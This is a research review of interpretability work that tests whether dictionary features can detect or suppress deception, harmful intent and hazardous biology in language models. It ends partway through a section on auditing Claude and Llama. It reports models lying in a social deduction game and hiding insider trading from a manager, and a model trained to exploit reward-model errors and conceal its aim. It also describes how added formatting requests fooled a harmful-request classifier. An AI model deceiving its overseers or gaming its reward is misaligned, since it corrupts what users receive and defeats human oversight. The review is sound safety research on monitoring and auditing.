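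DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested their features on transcripts from Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, uses an illegal tip and hides this from its manager. The deception features were again mostly inactive. But Gemma was only reading another model's lies, so this doesn't test whether the features are active when Gemma itself lies.

Each possible reason for the silence suggests a different follow-up:

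| Possible reason | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Run the feature on ordinary passages about deception |
| The label describes a topic and not an act | Compare its activity on the game's rules with its activity on the false speech |
| The relevant activity is at another layer | Repeat the search in every layer's dictionary |
| The dictionary has no feature for this kind of lie | Train a classifier on the raw activations and see whether it succeeds where every feature fails |
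| Gemma represents the lie as a move in a game | Compare it with lies told outside any game |

The Gemma experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it tested so few features and included no truthful speeches for comparison. Even so, someone who monitored Gemma with these four deception features would probably have missed most of these lies.

### Steering Llama without stopping the lies

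DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether deception features affect the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They describe a setting of −1 as suppressing a feature completely and +1 as raising it to its maximum. They hand-picked more than 100 features, many found by searching labels for deception, dishonesty and scheming, and used the Snails and Slugs version of the game. Llama, as leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1.

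Using the dashboard to hold a feature at zero changes nothing in the model if the feature is already at zero. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how active the Llama features were during the lies. If they were as inactive as the Gemma features, the failure to stop the lying by suppressing them adds little new evidence, because it only reflects that inactivity.

Suppressing one feature at a time is also a weak test if a large dictionary has split deception across many features, because the remaining ones can still produce the lie. Consistent with this, when DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed three features together as far as the dashboard allowed, Llama occasionally stopped lying, but its answers became much less coherent. They suggest that some of the incoherent answers may be cases where deception was successfully suppressed, if the ability to lie is closely tied to the ability to play the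 game at all.

The range of strengths was narrow compared with the Claude tests, which went up to ten times a feature's observed maximum, though the two scales may not be comparable. A wider range might not have helped, because Llama's answer was already incoherent with "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" at +1. Features for identity made it repeat phrases such as "I am" and "Who is". Goodfire's downloadable dictionary for this model covers only layer 50, and if the dashboard uses the same dictionary, the search also missed anything that happens at other layers.

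As a check on the dashboard, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered with a feature for bananas and stopped Llama from mentioning them. This shows that the controls work, but removing a concept with its own vocabulary is much easier than preventing the lie in the game, which consists of saying "Snail" instead of "Slug" when both words appear throughout the prompt. A fairer control would be another behaviour that uses ordinary words, such as agreeing with a user's mistake.

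An appendix lists two more exceptions. Raising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made Llama confess its role in the style of a public apology. A keyword search for deception would miss that label. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. This second result weakens the claim that the labels have nothing to do with lying, but like Anthropic's secrecy test, it doesn't show what the feature does when the model lies without steering.

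*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reduced deception in the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, by steering with an honesty vector instead of dictionary features. The model played *Among Us*, and only the impostors were steered. Their win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one version of the method and to 20% with another. Win rate is an indirect measure of lying, but the researchers chose these two versions because they cause no measurable loss of capability, so the impostors probably weren't losing through general incompetence. Steering can therefore affect Llama's honesty in a game like this, and the failure in *The Secret Agenda* probably has more to do with which features DeLeeuw and colleagues steered, or with how the dictionary divides up deception.

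### Insider trading without a lie

DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success with unlabelled features. They wrote 149 prompts based on the insider-trading scenario and sorted the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three groups. In "engagement" the model makes the trade, in "helpful" it finds the trade but doesn't make it, and "refusal" covers everything else. Most answers were refusals. They then ranked each feature by the difference in its mean activity between two of the groups:

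$$\left|\,\mathrm{mean}_{\text{engagement}} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{refusal}}\,\right|$$

Engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of the activations. DeLeeuw and colleagues present this as a separation of deceptive answers from compliant ones.

But the groups are based on whether the model traded, and trading on a tip is not a lie. A model that bought the shares and told its manager about the tip would count as engagement. In the original scenario, the deception comes afterwards, when the trader hides the real reason for the trade in its report to the manager.

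The features with the largest differences in a dictionary for a smaller Llama model support the same conclusion. Their labels are "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". An answer that places an order needs a quantity and the format of a trade, while a refusal is likely to mention the law, so one would expect any comparison of trades with refusals to turn up features for trading and regulation. These features could separate the two groups perfectly even if the model had no representation of honesty. DeLeeuw and colleagues, however, take them as a sign that the dictionary captures ethical decision-making.

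A better test would use only answers in which the model makes the trade, and compare honest reports of the trade with false ones. Both groups would then contain the same orders, quantities and talk of shares.

### Differences that arise by chance

Each dictionary has 65,000 features, so some will differ between any two groups of answers by chance. Even if none were related to insider trading, about 3,250 would pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. DeLeeuw and colleagues used the same 149 prompts to rank the features and draw their plots, so some of the top features may rank high because of chance patterns in those prompts.

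Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method for this problem, which also troubles geneticists who test thousands of genes at once. The method creates a "knockoff" of every feature. This is an artificial variable that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but was generated without any knowledge of the groups. A classifier then learns to tell the groups apart using features and knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the knockoff, the feature's score is

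$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature with no real connection to the groups is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are flukes. The method keeps all features that score at least $\tau$, which is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

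Here # means "the number of", and $q$ is the share of false finds that the researcher will tolerate.

Enkhbayar tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 4,096 sentences from positive and negative film reviews. Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activity from a dictionary of 32,768, and the method kept 129 of them with $q$ set to 0.1. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative scores, because (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09 and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 0.1.

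Some of the other 75% could be real features, so Enkhbayar goes too far in treating them as noise or spurious correlation. The method limits false positives but not misses, so a real but weak feature can fail. Its guarantee depends on modelling the features' activity with bell curves, which are only a rough fit for features that are often exactly zero. Starting with the most active features could also exclude a rare deception feature before the test begins.

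A knockoff test on the insider-trading features would remove some that were selected by chance, but it would probably keep "Quantity fields in structured data", because that feature really does differ between trades and refusals. No statistical correction can fix this, since the experiment compares trades with refusals rather than lies with truths.

A simpler safeguard against luck is to choose features on one set of texts and score them on another. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) picked the best feature for each class on 600 texts and tested it on 1,200 others. It scored features by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Raw coordinates of the model's activations, chosen and tested the same way, beat the average feature in all 18 settings, by margins from 0.0002 (negligible)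 to 0.1838 (large). The settings overlap, since they come from nine combinations of model and task, but the result shows why studies of features should include a comparison with raw activations.

### Choosing features by their activity

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, did not use labels to choose features. They gave chat models simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in, and asked for "True" or "False". One instruction told the model to be honest, another was neutral, and the last told it to be dishonest and answer incorrectly. These are the shares of correct answers on plain affirmative statements:

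| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Honest | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Dishonest | 10.3% | 15.9% |

Long and colleagues then averaged each feature's activity at the last token before the answer and compared the instructions layer by layer. Honest and neutral instructions produced similar patterns, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% overlap between the sets of active features. The dishonest instruction produced a much larger shift, which peaked at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. A dictionary from a very different depth might show much less of this shift, which is another reason it would help if *The Secret Agenda* reported its layer.

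They also picked the two features at each layer that changed most between the honest and dishonest instructions. In Llama, one feature in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, while one in layer 32 was active mainly under the dishonest instruction. Long and colleagues describe such features as an "honesty subspace" that could help build lie detectors.

A feature that differs between the honest and dishonest conditions may represent the instruction the model received rather than whether its answer is a lie. The honest instruction contains the words "honest", "truthful" and "correctly", and the dishonest one contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Attention has many layers in which to carry information about those words to the last token. The similarity of the honest and neutral conditions doesn't settle the question, since the model would mostly answer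 honestly without being told to.

Their data could help separate the two. Gemma often failed to follow the dishonest instruction, and on statements containing "not" it still gave the correct answer 44% of the time. Researchers could hold the instruction fixed and compare the correct answers with the incorrect ones. A feature that is equally active in both tracks the instruction, though some of the correct answers may be failed attempts to lie. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they did no steering or other causal test, so it is unknown whether these features help produce the false answers.

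### Using many features together

Several studies combine many features because a lie may not have a single feature. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) picked 1,598 features by keywords in their descriptions. They found that a classifier using all of them separated lies from honest answers well, though less well than one using raw activations.

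In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained classifiers on all 131,072 features in a dictionary from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. They used 1,000 examples from a general dataset of honest answers, fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the classifiers on four quite different kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC scores. For the middle columns, they trained the classifier on the general dataset. For the last two, they trained it on half of the same test set, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive.

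| Lie in the test set | General training, raw activations | General training, features | Same-set training, raw activations | Same-set training, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
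| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Features gave no clear advantage over raw activations. But with general training, only the first row is much above chance, so the other rows mostly compare two detectors that don't work. The same-set columns are a more useful comparison, and features and raw activations are nearly tied there. Moustafa and colleagues tested features from a single layer and did no significance tests. The dictionary also came from the base version of Gemma, so it may be a poor fit for lies told in conversation.

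The same-set scores show that the activations contain information that the general classifiers don't use. A classifier trained on one kind of lie doesn't necessarily detect another, so there is little reason to expect a feature labelled "deception" to cover them all. The last row is an extreme case, where a score of 0.31 means that the classifier usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to a direct fabrication, and they also attribute the score to differences between their training data and the test prompts. A classifier trained on made-up facts may also fail to distinguish a denial of dangerous knowledge from an ordinary refusal.

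The best layer also depended on the type of lie. A separate test on raw activations from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, compared a layer one-fifth of the way through the model with one two-thirds of the way through. Using the deeper layer raised a simple classifier's score from 0.76 to 0.84 on the model's false claims about itself, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers in harmful contexts. Someone who searches only one layer for deception features may therefore choose a layer that works well for one kind of lie and badly for another.

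Dictionaries can also lose information that the model has. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), researchers built artificial activations from chosen features, so they knew exactly when each feature was present. They scored detectors by F1, which reaches 1 only if a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. Classifiers trained on the raw activations averaged 0.974 on the most common features, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. A model could therefore represent a lie clearly even if no dictionary feature matches it well, and this is a credible explanation for why the deception features in Gemma stayed inactive.

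A monitor in use has to keep false alarms rare, and at that setting even a detector with an excellent AUROC can miss many lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a detector built on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of cases when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to flag 1%. A detector with the AUROC of 0.67 from the Gemma table would catch only about 8% of lies at the 2% setting if its scores followed normal distributions.

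## Weapons features in Claude and Gemma

A keyword search of feature labels has a good chance of finding weapons features, because text about weapons usually contains words that are rare elsewhere, such as "warhead" or "nerve agent". A labelling model that reads twenty passages about nerve agents will almost certainly write "nerve agents" in the label. Deception lacks this advantage, since a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether weapons features are useful for detecting harmful requests and for removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

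### Fourteen features for weapons and catastrophes

Templeton and colleagues, who found their Claude 3 Sonnet features mainly with prompts, list 14 under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks.

| Subject | Features | Published labels, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1M/814830 | Biological weapons or warfare |
| | 34M/18446190 | Biological weapons and viruses |
| | 34M/30909808 | Biological weapons, bioterrorism and warfare agents |
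| | 34M/25499719 | The threat of biological weapons |
| | 34M/17089207 | Terrorist groups using biological and chemical weapons |
| | 34M/11239388 | Accidental release or misuse of hazardous biological agents |
| Viruses | 34M/16424715 | Modifying viruses to make them more dangerous |
| | 34M/13801823 | Modifying viruses to make them more dangerous |
| | 34M/24325130 | Smallpox |
| Chemicals | 34M/29459261 | Chemical weapons and nerve agents |
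| | 34M/5454502 | Toxic or hazardous chemicals |
| Nuclear weapons | 1M/499914 | Steps in building a nuclear weapon |
| Catastrophes | 34M/11862209 | Fast-spreading disasters and epidemics |
| | 34M/8804180 | Possible catastrophic or existential risks |

The labels overlap a good deal. Three features from the largest dictionary have labels that amount to "biological weapons", and the two labels about modified viruses differ only in wording. Feature splitting may explain this. The features may well respond to different contexts, such as news reports and military history, but the labels don't include any. Someone looking for a single bioweapons feature to monitor or suppress couldn't choose one by its label.

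The headings also overlap. Under "Dangerous or criminal behavior", Templeton and colleagues list a feature (34M/25358058) for terrorists or states that acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and four others whose labels mention weapons or explosives. A keyword search ignores headings, so it would find 34M/25358058 as easily as the features in the table. But a search for "weapon" would return only eight of the 14 and miss both features for modified viruses.

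The main text describes one feature from the table, 34M/25499719, as related to the production of biological weapons, but its appendix label mentions only discussion of the threat. The appendix label fits the printed passages better, because they explain in general terms why such weapons are worrying, and none is a request for help.

Templeton and colleagues report no steering test of this feature, although they report one for the scam-email feature in the same part of the paper. They don't explain the omission. A successful test might have produced text that was unsafe to publish, but they could have checked the feature more safely, for example by suppressing it and measuring whether Claude got worse at multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology while remaining good at other biology.

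They list the wider problem as future work. They want to know which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also hope someone might eventually establish that controlling those features gives high assurance that Claude won't give such advice.

### Why a biology lecture can activate a weapons feature

A feature for the topic of biological weapons should be active whenever a text discusses them, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. A detector of harmful requests should be active only when someone wants help to cause harm. The two often disagree:

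| Text | Related to the topic? | Harmful request? |
|---|---|---|
| A lecture on how viruses mutate | Partly | No |
| A history of arms-control treaties | Yes | No |
| An instruction to count the words in a harmful request | Yes | No |
| The same harmful request, made in earnest | Yes | Yes |
| A harmful project split into routine laboratory questions | Barely | Yes |

A lecture on how viruses adapt to new hosts shares much of its vocabulary and many of its ideas with a discussion of modified viruses, so it could easily activate a feature such as 34M/16424715 even if the lecturer never mentions weapons. The model presumably uses some of the same concepts to process both texts, so this activation wouldn't be a fault in the feature.

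A feature that is active on every question about dangerous pathogens would make a seriously flawed monitor. If people sent a model a million such questions, 100 of them harmful, the feature would catch all 100 but also flag the 999,900 harmless ones. To reduce these false positives, researchers have to combine features or find one that responds to what the person is asking for.

### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

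In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the results like early experiments shared at a lab meeting. Nobody picked features by their labels. The classifier could use the whole dictionary, and training decided which features mattered:

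$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i m_i\Big), \qquad m_i = \max_t a_{i,t}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at token $t$, so $m_i$ is its highest activity anywhere in the prompt. The feature's weight is $w_i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability of harm. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and leaves a fairly short list of features that a person can inspect.

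Max-pooling takes each feature's maximum activation over the prompt. The alternative is to use only the features active at the last token, which might be part of a polite sign-off. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which helps it find a hazardous phrase in the middle of a long message but also gives it more opportunities to learn irrelevant patterns.

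For comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the raw activations from the same middle layer. They ran the comparison on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, using model-generated prompts and a separate dataset called "human".

- On the synthetic prompts, features with max-pooling did about as well as raw activations or slightly better.
- On the "human" dataset, raw activations did slightly better than features for Claude 3 Sonnet.
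- On synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or put into an encoding called base64, features had an AUROC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90.

The third result is the best evidence for features. In a similar example, a biology student asks about recovering from pneumonia, either in full sentences or in text-message spelling. The raw-activation classifier's rating changed with the spelling, while the feature classifier rated both versions harmless.

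These experiments did not directly test the 14 published features. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text with extra biology, which made up as much as 90% of the text for the dictionary behind the translation result. They also found that the dictionary and the classifier needed training text in the dialogue format the model had learned from. The published Claude dictionaries were trained without the extra biology or the dialogues, so they would probably have done worse.

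The part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct alone worked about as well for classification as the features did. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest shrinkage, which would leave a faint copy of every feature in the unreconstructed part. If so, suppressing a weapons feature might leave some information about weapons in the model.

### An irrelevant feature and a readable rule

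Because the feature classifier is readable, Bricken and colleagues could see when it had learned to rely on an irrelevant cue. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers added three formatting requests, one at a time, to each of 300 harmful prompts, making 900 altered prompts. Both classifiers now rated almost all of them harmless. So the raw-activation classifier had learned the same false rule, but nobody could have read it from the weights. Phrases the researchers found by inspecting raw activations, mostly polite thanks, fooled the classifiers far less often.

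Removing the formatting feature and retraining the classifier lowered performance on several synthetic datasets but left it about the same on the "human" one. The drop isn't a good argument for keeping the feature, because a classifier that learns an accidental pattern in its training set scores higher on any test set with the same pattern.

The researchers also trained small decision trees, which classify a prompt by checking whether one feature is active, then another. A simplified tree used just three features, one for dangerous pathogens and two for practical steps in turning one into a weapon. Combining these features can help distinguish requests for help with a weapon from general discussion of pathogens. For example, a lecture on infectious disease would activate the pathogen feature but probably not the other two. However, all three might still be active for a lecture on the history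 of biological warfare, and the trees were less accurate than the full classifiers.

### DeepMind's negative results on harmful intent

In a harder test in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent of any kind in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They chose the task partly because they expected dictionaries to do well. They thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns and therefore cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

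The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, some disguised with jailbreaks, and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as requests to count the words in it. The final test had 3,850 prompts and used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals. A topic feature should fail on many of these prompts, because the same alarming text can appear in both harmful and harmless ones.

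Two methods of choosing features gave similar results. One ranked features by the difference between their average activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and the other used the same kind of penalty as Anthropic's classifier. The baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations.

| Detector | On familiar kinds of prompt | On unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
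| Best single feature | Failed to fit the training set | Below the probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the probe |

This is the opposite of what Smith and colleagues predicted. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries hadn't been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the researchers trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap. They also fitted a linear probe to the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the model's activations. With the original dictionary, the AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary was evidently losing information that helps to recognise harmful intent when it is disguised in a new way.

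They offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and may depend on the judgement of the people who labelled the prompts. Alternatively, the model may represent it clearly while the dictionary lacks a feature for it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Even so, someone who needs a detector for harmful requests and has labelled examples should start with a linear probe.

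Several differences between the studies could explain why features came closer to matching raw activations in Anthropic's test. Bioweapons have a distinctive vocabulary, and Anthropic trained its dictionaries on extra biology data, whereas the harmful intent studied in Gemma can concern any subject. The studies also used different models and data, and max-pooling helped much more in Anthropic's. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma gathers information about harm at the marker that ends the user's turn, which would leave less to gain from pooling over the rest of the prompt.

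Features helped find mistakes in the data. One that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training the final detectors, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods without a dictionary could also identify such accidental patterns.

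The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind test doesn't really test dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe, because there is no strong reason why using few concepts should help. He thinks it would be fairer to let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind report, replied that a method should help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the dictionaries failed to find the right concepts.

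Both points seem reasonable. The result shows that finding a weapons feature in Gemma isn't enough to build a good monitor. It doesn't show that Gemma's weapons features have bad labels, since a feature can identify a topic very well but still be poor at identifying intent.

DeepMind gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, citing this result and other disappointing work on steering, detection and unlearning. It still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. General doubts about sparse autoencoders have continued into 2026, when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reported that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features used to build an artificial dataset.

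### Removing hazardous biology from Gemma

Unlearning means making a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. The usual test for hazardous biology is WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to lower Gemma's score by suppressing features.

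They measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active in the benchmark's "forget" texts, which are research papers, and in general text from Wikipedia. They discarded features active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the papers.

This procedure finds features of biology papers, which aren't necessarily features for weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cell-biology feature is active on 5% of the tokens in the papers and 0.3% in Wikipedia, while a biological-weapons feature is active on 0.1% and 0.01%, respectively. The cell-biology feature ranks much higher because cells come up far more often than weapons in research papers.

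Their main example is feature 9163 from the middle layer of the first-generation Gemma 2B, which activates on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and fitness. They tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. When they set the feature to zero, Gemma still gave the right answer with over 99% probability. The answer began to change when they set it between −10 and −15, and at about −20 Gemma chose a wrong answer with over 99% probability. Without intervention, the feature's highest activation in the WMDP-bio dataset was 10.88.

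Suppressing the feature by switching it off did nothing. The researchers had to push the model hard in the opposite direction to have an effect, and it then became confidently wrong instead of uncertain. When they tried all 24 orderings of the four options, Gemma got 19 wrong.

Farrell and colleagues then suppressed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3. They set each feature to a fixed negative value only where it was active. They compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on the texts to be forgotten while preserving them on Wikipedia. Suppressing features could lower the WMDP-bio score about as far as RMU did. It did more damage than RMU to the model's answers on unrelated questions, but less to its predictions on ordinary web text.

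The researchers also ran a test in which they still used each feature to decide when to intervene, but pushed the model in a random feature's direction. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge, so the original directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, apparently because the feature only detected relevant text and any large push would disrupt the answer.

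The questions are an imperfect measure of hazardous knowledge. The longest option is correct 42% of the time. Farrell and colleagues tested the older model only on the 172 questions it answered correctly in every order of the options, and it could answer 39 of those in every order without seeing the question.

### A gate that improved the result

In 2025, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reversed the unfavourable comparison with RMU. They rated each feature by the average square of its activity, kept those with the highest ratings on the forget texts relative to Wikipedia, and took the top features from that group. Before suppressing anything, their method checks the whole prompt by computing

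$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with at least one chosen feature active}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

If $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold, the method sets all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is the 95th percentile of $\rho$ over the Wikipedia texts. If it were 0.2, a 40-token question with 12 such tokens would have a $\rho$ of 0.3 and trigger the intervention, while a history question that mentions a virus once would not.

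These results are for Gemma 2 2B, on questions the unaltered model answered correctly in every order. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues report the settings that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions.

| Method | WMDP-bio questions still correct | Unrelated questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Features without a gate, as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.22% | 99.03% |
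| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| Features with a gate | 29.64% | 99.34% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the gated method removes nearly all the measurable knowledge. The model's writing did not get worse, as scored on a separate benchmark. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also argues for suppressing features only under certain conditions. So the claim that features are worse than fine-tuning for unlearning is out of date, at least on this benchmark.

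The unrelated questions cover history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Farrell and colleagues deliberately left out biology, and Muhamed and colleagues used the same four subjects for their biology test, so a method that made Gemma forget most of virology could still get an excellent score. The gate doesn't solve this, because its threshold separates the prompts from Wikipedia text in general. A lecture on natural selection might well have enough active tokens to trigger it.

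WMDP supplies a better contrast. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), its "retain" texts are general biology papers, chosen to exclude the papers and topics behind the questions. Even this contrast may not isolate hazardous knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports difficulty with the WMDP texts, especially in biology, and suggests that the collections differ in many incidental ways. A method can learn to distinguish the collections by those differences without removing the knowledge that the questions test.

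*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project, trained a small dictionary of 6,144 features for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using about 222 texts close to hazardous biology as well as harmless biology texts. In addition to the usual penalties, training rewarded the dictionary for representing the two groups differently. The separation held throughout training, but with so few hazardous texts it could still reflect differences in style or source. The project's main Gemma 2 results come from an ordinary Gemma Scope dictionary, so they don't show whether the specialised one better distinguishes dangerous requests from biology lectures.

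## Feature searches in audits of later Claude models

Researchers who search a dictionary for weapons or deception features have to choose the concept in advance. An auditor usually can't, because the task is to find out what bad habit or aim a particular model may have picked up during training. Since 2025 Anthropic has used dictionaries for this purpose, first on a model that its staff had deliberately corrupted and then on new Claude models before release. Most of the evidence from these audits comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

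### A model trained to please its scorer

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit in which one group of researchers gave a model a secret aim and four other teams tried to discover it.

The aim is based on a weakness in training with reward models. If a reward model makes systematic mistakes when it scores answers, the chat model can learn to exploit them.

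The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, whatever the dish. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model, to do three things:

1. It learned about the 52 mistakes from model-written documents that presented them as facts.
2. It learned to exploit 47 of them in its answers.
3. It learned never to admit why it behaved this way, partly because the researchers taught it that reward models penalise such admissions.

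The researchers tested the model on the other five mistakes, and on new ones introduced only during testing, to check that it had acquired a general aim and not 47 separate habits. It exploited mistakes that it had never practised exploiting. The only link between these behaviours is the belief that they score well, so Anthropic concludes that the model behaves this way to get a high score.

Anthropic calls the aim reward-model sycophancy. The model tries to score well with the reward model rather than please the user. Someone who asks for an omelette recipe gets unwanted chocolate in it, but no compliments. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes another of the invented mistakes: reward models mark down health answers advising the user to see a doctor. A model that exploited this mistake could seriously harm the user.

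Searching for "flattery" would target praise, and searching for "agreeing with the user" would target deference to the wrong party. A good label for the relevant feature would be something like "systematic errors in the models that score AI answers", but an auditor would have to know about the problem already to search for that.

### How a dictionary led to the answer

The auditing teams knew nothing about how their colleagues had trained the model. Three teams had access to a sample of the training data, which included the planted documents, and the fourth did not.

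The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a supposedly hidden scratchpad for the model to continue, and it sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

Three teams correctly blamed errors in reward models and identified the 52 errors. The key step was finding the planted documents. The team without the training data failed.

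The best-performing team found the documents with a dictionary, after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The search went roughly like this:

1. The researcher gave the model a prompt such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. The researcher went through the features, looking at the training texts on which each was most active.
3. One feature was most active on passages about the errors of reward models.
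4. Those passages led to the planted documents. With these in hand, a team could read the list of mistakes or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

Like most of the searches of Claude 3 Sonnet, this one used a prompt to find a feature, but it took the training data to show what the feature meant. The search also benefited from the dictionary's training, which, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, had included the planted documents. A dictionary trained only on ordinary text might have had no feature for errors that the researchers had just invented.

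### Whether ordinary search would have done as well

At first the researchers were astonished, because they seemed to have extracted something the model was thinking about and hiding. Then they noticed that the prompt and the planted documents were both about AI systems with unintended behaviour.

They tested this simpler explanation by running a semantic search over the training documents, with the same sentence as the query. The search found the planted documents just as well without using the model's internals.

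They then tried a harder case, in which an auditor has noticed only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. Semantic search with the recipe as the query returns more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about cooking and others about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and concluded that they cause the model to add the chocolate.

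The switching test matters because the planted documents discuss chocolate in recipes, so a feature learned from them might be active on any chocolate omelette, even if it had no influence on what the model wrote. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for this test and no comparison with random features. The test is stronger evidence for the claim that the model uses what it learned from the documents than for the claim that it is aiming for a high score. The best evidence for the second claim is still how the model behaves on mistakes it never practised.

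Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It also warned that in a real audit, the training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model. Overall, it thought the work didn't yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

### A standard dictionary on a corrupted Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same planted documents. They used a standard Goodfire dictionary that had not been trained on those documents. They summed each feature's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across all prompts in one of their training sets, and looked at the top 20 features.

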